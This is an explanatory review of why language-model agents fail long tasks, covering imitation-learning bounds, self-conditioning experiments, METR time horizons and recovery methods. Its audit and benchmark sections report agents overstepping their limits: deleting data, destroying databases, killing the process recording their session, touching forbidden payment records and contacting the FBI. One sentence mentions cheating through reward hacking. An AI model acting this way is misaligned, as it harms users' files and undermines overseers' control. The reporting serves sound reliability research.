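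In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that behaviour cloning often needs much less data than the quadratic results suggest. They trained the policy with *logarithmic loss*. For each expert action in the demonstrations, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the policy gave that action. Language models use the same loss in pre-training.

Suppose the expert is deterministic and its policy is one of |Π| candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after n demonstrations is at most

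8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 14% of R. If a run earns at most 1 for completing the task, the regret is at most 0.14 however long the task is. If every step can earn 1, then R = T, and the bound is 14 for a task of 100 steps and 140 for one of 1,000. The data needed to keep regret below a fixed amount then grows in proportion to T rather than T².

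The εT² bound remains correct, because policies with the same error rate can spread their mistakes differently. Suppose each run has 100 steps. Policy C disagrees with the expert at every step in 1% of runs and never in the others, while Policy D disagrees exactly once in every run. Both have an error rate of 1%. If one disagreement can ruin a run, Policy C loses at most 1% of the available reward, but Policy D can lose all of it.

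Policy D is also easy to rule out, because it contradicts the first demonstration, while the expert's policy contradicts none. Policy C may go undetected for about 100 demonstrations, but it does little damage. The older analysis combined Policy C's slow detection with Policy D's heavy losses.

Foster and colleagues avoid this by counting runs instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that a policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Regret is at most R × ρ, because a run without a departure earns the same reward as the expert's. For a deterministic expert, ρ is the same in the expert's runs as in the policy's own, since the states are the same up to the first departure. The change in state distribution therefore doesn't add to the loss. When only the error rate per step is known, ρ could be as high as Tε, and with R = T the bound is again εT².

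The result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, nothing rules out a policy like D, and training that only counts disagreements can then leave regret on the order of RTε. Logarithmic loss avoids the extra factor of T only if some candidate comes close to the expert over whole runs, a stronger requirement than a low error rate per step.

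It also matters whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. A policy with separate parameters for each step has more to learn in a longer task, and log|Π| grows with T. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the bound on regret grows as follows:

| | Total reward has a fixed limit | Each step can earn up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same parameters at every step** | No growth | In proportion to T |
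| **Separate parameters for each step** | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |

The T² in the last cell agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues, whose learner may need a different rule at every step.

An expert that acts partly at random is harder to copy. When each step can give a reward of 1, the data needed grows with the square of the number of steps, T², in the worst case, even if all steps share the same parameters. The growth is linear again if no single action, good or bad, can change the later return by much.

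Foster and colleagues also prove that questioning the expert can't, in general, remove the linear growth. They construct a task with two states and two candidate policies where a wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 1, yet every method's regret is at least a constant times T/n. Questioning the expert can still help in particular tasks. In one example, the expert's first action follows a complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, while behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule. Foster and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, and expect interaction to help in practice for reasons the theory doesn't yet describe well.

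Foster and colleagues varied the length of a task from 50 to 500 steps. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The experts were neural networks trained with reinforcement learning and then made deterministic. The clones had the same architecture, so a clone could in principle match its expert. The researchers scaled rewards so that the expert's total averaged about 1 at every length.

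In Walker2d, regret depended little on the length of the run. In BeamRider, it fell slightly as runs became longer, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples. Because of the scaling, a flat curve means the clone loses a constant share of the expert's reward, so the number of points lost can still grow with the length of the run.

Regret did grow with length in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, and it grew slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer. They roughly measured complexity by the size of the expert network's weights, which grew strongly in the bracket task and much less in the driving game. The experiments were designed to meet the theory's assumptions, and they support it under those conditions. They don't show that a clone will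 perform well on longer tasks when it can't represent its expert or when those tasks require new skills.

### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements works when there are only a few possible actions. With continuous actions, a robot that turns a joint by 2.01 degrees when the expert chose 2.00 counts as disagreeing, and almost any learned policy will do this at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner can fit a smooth function with an average error of about 1/n and still almost never reproduce its exact value. Both ε and ρ are then close to 1, so neither εT² nor Foster and colleagues' bound is useful. The loss instead depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

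Small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for tasks where the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. A learner can make its average error on the expert's data small. But if its policy is also smooth and deterministic, in the worst case its loss when it acts for T steps is at least about 1.05^T times the smallest error achievable on that data, until the loss reaches a ceiling. Leaving constants aside, the factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help, and neither does learning from the same data in a different way, such as offline reinforcement learning.

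Suppose a single number, x, measures a robot's deviation from its course. At each step, the system multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1 and then adds the robot's correction. The learner doesn't know which multiplier it faces. A correction of −1.1x brings x to zero if the multiplier is 1.1, but makes the deviation 2.2 times as large if the multiplier is −1.1. With no correction, the deviation grows by 10% per step in either case. No correction that is a fixed multiple of x shrinks the deviation in both cases.

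This system is unstable if left alone. The full construction gets the same effect from two stable systems with two coordinates each. In the demonstrations that start near the target, only the second coordinate varies, and the two systems and their experts look identical. The experts differ in how they correct the first coordinate, and either expert would destabilise the other's system. Other demonstrations start elsewhere and require the learner to copy a complicated function. It can't do this exactly, so in use it makes a small error in the first coordinate and has to correct it without having seen how.

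In one version of the pair, the first coordinate is multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in one system and by −0.875 + a in the other, where a is the strength of the learner's correction. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.3125, the multiplier has a magnitude of about 1.19 in both systems, so an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 0.03 after 20 steps and almost 1 after 40. Doing nothing would be safe, because the second coordinate damps the first. But the expert's response to the second coordinate cancels this damping, and a learner that copies the response cancels it too.

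The problem disappears if the learner knows the dynamics, since it can then restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. It also disappears in theory if the expert's demonstrations cover enough variation around its usual path, for instance because of random disturbances. The loss from ordinary behaviour cloning then grows at most in proportion to T for a given training error, provided that the expert keeps the system stable and the error is small enough. If the system may be unstable when left alone and the demonstrations lack this variation, the worst-case factor is 2^T in systems with enough dimensions, whichever policy is chosen.

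More complicated policies can help for stable systems. In the one-dimensional example, a robot can alternate between corrections of −1.1x and +1.1x. One of the first two corrections must be right, so x reaches zero after at most two steps and stays there. A robot with a memory can also work out the multiplier from the result of its first action.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods that are common in robotics on a simulated version of their stable construction:

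- *Diffusion Policy* uses a generative model to sample actions. Its errors grew less than those of ordinary behaviour cloning.
- *Action chunking* commits to several actions at a time without checking the result of each. Combined with Diffusion Policy in chunks of four or eight actions, it reduced errors further and avoided exponential growth.
- *Replica noising*, a form of data augmentation, also did better than ordinary behaviour cloning.

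Chunking probably works here because the stable system damps errors while the robot isn't reacting to them. For the same reason, it could be dangerous in a system that needs constant correction. Random actions kept the first coordinate closer to zero than any of the learned policies did, although they weren't based on the expert's behaviour. Simchowitz and colleagues describe their evidence for complex policies as very preliminary, and it comes from a system they built to be hard.

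As the ordinary clone trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its errors in use grew. Foster and colleagues saw the opposite in Walker2d, where logarithmic loss on held-out demonstrations closely tracked the clone's reward. Walker2d also has continuous actions, so errors need not grow exponentially in tasks that have them. But designers can't tell from a low error on the expert's data which kind of task a robot faces, so they have to run the policy to find out.

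## Do language-model agents fail long tasks because errors compound?

Language-model agents often do well on short tasks and fail longer ones made up of similar steps. A common explanation is that errors compound, but people use this phrase for two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that an agent has to get every step right, so its chance of success shrinks with each extra step. The other is that making one mistake makes an agent more likely to make another.

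### The pⁿ model

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and any mistake fails the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives the length that the agent completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
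|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

This is the case from the previous section in which the first mistake loses everything, except that the measure is completed tasks instead of reward. It doesn't assume that making one mistake raises the chance of another.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used a slide to call language models that write one token at a time "doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), who trace similar assumptions to that talk in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, stress how quickly the length of task an agent can finish grows as its accuracy improves. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step would hardly show on a test of single questions, yet it makes that length ten times as great. Both conclusions assume that accuracy stays constant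 and that agents never correct a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only as an illustration.

### A long task with nothing to plan

An agent can also fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or lacked necessary knowledge. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

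A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An old mistake doesn't count again, so a fall in accuracy per turn means the model is making new mistakes more often.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and didn't let them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell over later turns. The best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have given a 50% chance. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when they did only one of these, so the difficulty was in combining the two while keeping track of the total.

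Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls simply because the conversation gets longer. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many of these were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A plausible cause is that pre-training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and after a long list of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

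Larger models completed many more turns, even though most of the smaller ones did equally well on the first turn. Increasing model size also largely removed the harm from a longer history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse when it did.

The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model towards correct answers rather than likely continuations. The set-up may also have helped, because it deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step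 did not remove the effect.

Reasoning also lets a model do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the pⁿ model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 9,800 steps.

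This experiment gives good causal evidence because the researchers changed only the earlier answers and observed the effect on later ones. But the task is very different from real work, since a running total has one correct value at each turn and the model can't test its answer against anything. The models also date from 2025. For a rough comparison, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for mistakes influenced by earlier ones. They found a similar pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores). They acknowledge that judging steps in these tasks is subjective.

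### A half-life for agents

METR's time horizons seem at first to offer a much larger test of the pⁿ model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to an agent's success at tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that this is not the length of time an AI can work alone.

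In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

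A constant failure rate fixes the ratio between time horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-performing model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise. Across six agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

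Later results fitted a constant failure rate less well. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% time horizon would have been 93 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but it was 27 minutes.

Ord changed his mind after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the constant-rate model:

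chance of success = 2^−(t/h)^k

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. If k = 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), reports, k was significantly below 1 for every model and usually about 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37. At k = 0.6 the 80% time horizon is about 15% of the 50% one, which would give Opus 4.5 about 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for this model was no lower than for the others, and suspected noise.

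### How easy and hard tasks produce the same gap

METR's curve doesn't establish that agents make fewer mistakes once they are well into a task, because it combines many different tasks. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates looks like a single falling rate.

Suppose that at every length, 60% of tasks are easy for an agent and 40% are hard. Its half-life is 18 hours of human time on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones. The failure rate is constant within each group.

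| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 6% | 58% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

The 80% time horizon is 28 minutes and the 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly what METR measured for Opus 4.5. The overall success rate drops quickly at first because the agent fails most of the hard tasks that take more than an hour or two. It then drops slowly because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

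I chose these numbers to match, so they don't show that mixing is the true explanation.

 

They do show that the two time horizons can be far apart even when the failure rate is constant within each task. A wide gap therefore doesn't show whether one mistake leads to another. Researchers have to examine individual runs to find that out.

### Where METR's measurements run out

METR's curve typically has a wider gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons than Ord's constant rate predicts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% time horizon about a fifth of the 50% one. Ord reports that METR's curve fits only slightly better than Hamilton's. But the 99% time horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's, so nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

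The 80% figures are also unreliable. One commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that these figures depend mostly on the statistician's prior assumptions because there is so little data per task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks that take a human between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025.

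METR has since enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of these take eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed humans on only five of them and estimated the rest. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Two months later, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

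METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer agents have nearly outgrown even the larger suite. On its tracker, METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was already at that limit. Agents can also distort the figures by cheating, a problem that falls under reward hacking.

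### What happens after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined individual steps in 2,518 runs. Of the runs, 1,851 came from TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal, 565 from versions of SWE-bench, where they repair software, and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Runs averaged about 30 steps on TerminalBench and SWE-bench and 10 on BixBench, and some reached 200. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

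A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision that changes something, instead of just reading a file.
- The decision is wrong on the evidence that the agent had at the time.
- It takes the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. For software engineering and computer use, Rahman and colleagues also took labels for every step from existing datasets, then checked and standardised them.

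Read literally, the third condition would mean that agents could never recover from a mistake. Agents often did recover, so the annotators must have applied it more loosely. They may also have found it easier to call a step wrong when the run later failed, which would make recovery look rarer than it is.

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but only 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test shows a coding agent that something is wrong, and a passing one confirms the repair, whereas a terminal task may offer no such check.

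In both software engineering and computer use, agents recovered from the mistake about as often when they overlooked it as when they noticed it. They overlooked it in 76% of software engineering cases, according to a language model that read their reasoning, but usually noticed it in computer use. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery results and the comparisons between domains as directional because the samples are small, and their paper still contains placeholders for some of these analyses.

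Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. A language model classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new and the rest as following from earlier ones. In the last third, it classified 39% as new.

This looks like self-conditioning in real work, but the comparison has the same weakness as METR's curve. Agents make more mistakes at every step of a hard task, so a wrong step is partly a sign that the task is hard. If an agent follows a bad plan for ten steps, all ten may also be labelled wrong even though the agent made only one bad decision. Both effects would make mistakes cluster even if no mistake caused another.

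About 43% of the failed runs, 588 in all, had no turning point the annotators could identify. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as failures that built up over several weak decisions, though some might instead contain a mistake the annotators missed. Either way, a model in which one wrong step ruins the run doesn't describe them well. Most failures were also hard to spot from the end of the run, since about 84% ended on a step the annotators considered correct. That figure is partly a result of the method, because a failed run with no marked mistake always counts as ending on a correct step.

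### Why clustered errors leave more clean runs

For a given average error rate, clustering makes long tasks more likely to succeed than the pⁿ model predicts, because mistakes concentrated in a few runs leave the others without any. Policies C and D in the previous section showed the same effect.

In the software engineering figures from Rahman and colleagues, the chance of a mistake is 3.0% after a correct step (a) and 40.4% after a wrong one (b). Over a long run, the share of wrong steps settles at a/(a + 1 − b), which is 0.030/(0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8%. If mistakes were independent at that rate, a 30-step run would have no mistakes with probability 0.952³⁰, or about 23%. With clustering, the chance of a mistake is 3.0% per step until the first one occurs, so the probability is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%.

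| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Clean 30-step runs if errors are independent | 23% | 3% |
| Clean 30-step runs if errors cluster | 40% | 20% |
| Runs with no marked mistake in the data | 54% | 55% |

The average error rates here are close to the 4.3% and 10.9% in the labelled data. But the data contain even more clean runs than the clustered calculation predicts. Variation in run length explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from differences between tasks, with many runs easy enough to have hardly any mistakes and a few having a great many.

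The two claims about compounding are therefore hard to combine. If the first mistake always fails the task, the chance of success is 0.97³⁰ whether the error rate after a mistake is 3% or 40%. Clustering lowers the success rate only where agents could otherwise recover, because they have to stop making new mistakes before they can repair the old one.

### Damage in successful runs

Counting successes also misses harm that the task's score doesn't measure. In a safety audit of all the runs, one language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, most commonly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. It classified none of them as necessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk.

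Some of these runs counted as solved. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, it killed the process that was recording its session. More than half of the unsafe actions occurred in steps that the annotators had labelled correct, because a step can help complete the task and still destroy something else.

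Runs scored as solved rarely contained an irreversible, destructive action. There were between 3 and 14 such runs out of about 1,150, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2%, depending on which of two language models judged them. The range is wide because the two models disagreed most on this judgement, but even the lower figure would matter to a company that runs agents thousands of times a day on its own files.

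### When success drops suddenly

Under the pⁿ model, each extra subtask of equal difficulty multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, so the first few additions reduce it by the most percentage points. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found a different pattern with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled stages, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

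Success rates typically held steady or declined gently at first, then fell sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions to website tasks and after more extensions to operating system and database tasks. In simulated robot tasks, success fell steeply almost immediately. A plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that agents become less likely to complete each subtask as the task grows. However, one extension can add several steps, and later additions may be harder than earlier ones, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to confirm this.

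A language model also sorted the failures into seven types, among which poor planning and forgetting were prominent. In one example of forgetting, an agent is told never to touch a company's payment records but much later proposes a change to them, although the instruction is still in its context. This can happen without an earlier mistake because, as in the running-total experiment, length alone can hurt performance.

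Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but two models released in 2025 are limited evidence for that. They also checked the classifications against a human's on only 40 runs. Agreement was high (kappa of 0.84), but two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61).

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Backlund and Petersson (2025), tests agents on easy work over a much longer period. Each agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and some then fell into loops that they rarely escaped. In one run, an agent wrongly decided that the business had failed, tried to close it and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

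These breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. They look more like self-conditioning, because the agent misunderstands something small and then keeps building on it. The models are old by now, and the failed runs are better evidence that errors can build up this way than of how often they do today.

### Incoherent or systematic failure

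An agent that attempts the same task many times should fail in many different ways if small early mistakes send its runs off in different directions, but in the same way each time if it has learned the wrong goal or holds a false belief. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) measures this by splitting a model's error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. The paper calls the share of error due to variance *incoherence*.

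Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 100%.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. In several settings, larger models were less coherent than smaller ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

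Incoherence would be expected to grow if random slips spread through a run, but it would also grow if models reason for longer on problems where they are guessing. Because incoherence is a share of the error, it can rise while systematic error stays the same or grows. The result is a reason to doubt that most long-task failures come from one stable flaw, but it doesn't rule out rarer failures that do.

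### How much of the compounding account holds

The pⁿ model is right to multiply per-step success rates when a single mistake makes the whole task fail, and longer tasks of this kind do require much lower error rates. In many tasks, though, an agent can recover from a mistake. Coding agents that could run tests solved most tasks even after making mistakes, so we can't conclude from a per-step error rate alone that long tasks are infeasible. A constant failure rate is a useful first approximation, but it doesn't fit METR's newer data, and we can't tell from those data what happens within a run.

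There is convincing evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes when models do the running-total task without reasoning before they answer. For agents doing real work, the evidence is suggestive, because mistakes cluster strongly but hard tasks and bad plans could account for much of the clustering. A direct test would copy a real run at some step, insert a mistake into one copy and let the agent finish both. Comparing many such pairs would show how much damage the mistake does when the task, agent and earlier steps are the same.

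## What keeps a long task on course after a mistake?

Designers can make mistakes rarer, help a system recover from them, or prevent them from doing permanent damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) quantifies these options with a simple model. At each step, an agent that is on course has a 3% chance of going off course. An agent that is off course has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly, and may also have a chance of recovering.

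| | Chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No chance of getting back on course | 11% |
| Same, with irreversible failure half as likely (2.5%) | 24% |
| Same, with mistakes half as likely (1.5%) | 31% |
| 25% chance per step of getting back on course | 64% |
| All three improvements | 88% |

Wang, Wen and colleagues calculated the effect of recovery, and the other rows apply the same formula. The rates are invented, so they can't show which remedy works best for real agents. But they show how much recovery can matter, since reaching 64% without it would require cutting the error rate from 3% to about 0.6%.

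### Splitting a task and voting on each step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the error rate in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

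Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

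1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, which leaves a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 99%.

| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

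The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At 99% accuracy, a task ten times as long would need a lead of five instead of four. In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting on each step works here because the moves are separable. Each call needs only the current position, so it doesn't have to read a long history that might include earlier mistakes. If each call made many moves, two calls would count as the same vote only if their whole sequences matched. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at 99% accuracy, voting on 100 moves at a time costs about twice as much as voting on single moves, and voting on 1,000 at a time costs more than 10,000 times as much.

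The answers must also be easy to compare and check. Two calls that produce the same move give identical answers, whereas two correct repairs to a program may have no lines in common. The puzzle has a known right move in every position, so the researchers could measure the model's accuracy on a sample before paying for the full run.

Finally, the errors must be largely independent. Suppose that in one position the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and if it needs a lead of ten, less than 2% of the time. More voting makes the result worse, and one such position is enough to spoil a million-step run.

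Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced repeated errors.

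A short program can solve the puzzle, and the prompt already contained the strategy, so the experiment shows that voting can make a model carry out a known plan very reliably. Voting doesn't help when the plan is wrong, because it would select the correct next step of a bad plan. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents split up tasks and vote on how to split them, but have tried this only on multiplying large numbers.

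### Finding the first mistake

When steps can't be put to a vote, an agent could review its own work. But Chen and colleagues note that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside feedback. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, agents noticed their first mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven.

A second model can review the run instead. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 of their labelled runs and tested how well six leading models could find the first mistake in each failed run. On software engineering, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step in 26.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7.2%. On computer use, GPT-5.5 did best with 32.3%. Scores were higher on the much shorter science runs, where GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%.

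Naming the exact step is a strict test, and the human annotators didn't always agree on which step it was. GPT-5.5 picked a step within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of software engineering runs, which might be close enough to help someone find a bug.

The models also had trouble telling whether a run contained a mistake at all. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but only 61% of the runs it flagged were faulty. Flagging runs at random would have been right about 51% of the time, since about 51% of the runs in that set were faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the faulty runs.

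Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. Scout first learned to reproduce explanations that Gemini 3 Flash had written for each label. It then wrote its own explanations and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for verdicts that matched the labels.

The choice of reward mattered because most steps are correct. In a run with 26 correct steps and 4 wrong ones, a verifier that calls every step correct is right about 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the wrong ones. Averaging the two rates would give it a score of 50%, even though it found no mistakes. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the rates instead, which gives zero. For faulty runs, this product made up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depended on whether Scout recognised that the run contained a mistake.

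They report that Scout finds the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. Scout scored each attempt on how likely it was to be correct, and the highest-scoring attempt became the answer.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
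| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's gain there is seven or eight tasks. Most of Scout's training runs also came from terminal tasks. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is small, and another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, already solved 76.8% in a single attempt. On the science benchmark BixBench, which was not used to train Scout, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Together, these results are good evidence that a small specialised verifier can choose better than a large general one, at least on tasks similar to those it trained on.

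Choosing among several attempts multiplies the computation needed for each task. The number of attempts per task was five on Terminal-Bench, about three on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on BixBench. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment. Otherwise, five attempts to pay a bill could send five payments, and choosing the best attempt afterwards wouldn't undo the other four.

A verifier might do more good by stopping an agent mid-run. Rahman and colleagues propose this, but their tests of Scout with agents cover only finished runs. False alarms would matter more during a run, since each would interrupt work that was going well.

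### Training on a model's own mistakes

An outside verifier doesn't make an agent any better at recovering. Training can do so if the data include the situations that follow the agent's own mistakes, which is how DAgger improved on behaviour cloning. *On-policy distillation* brings the same idea to language models:

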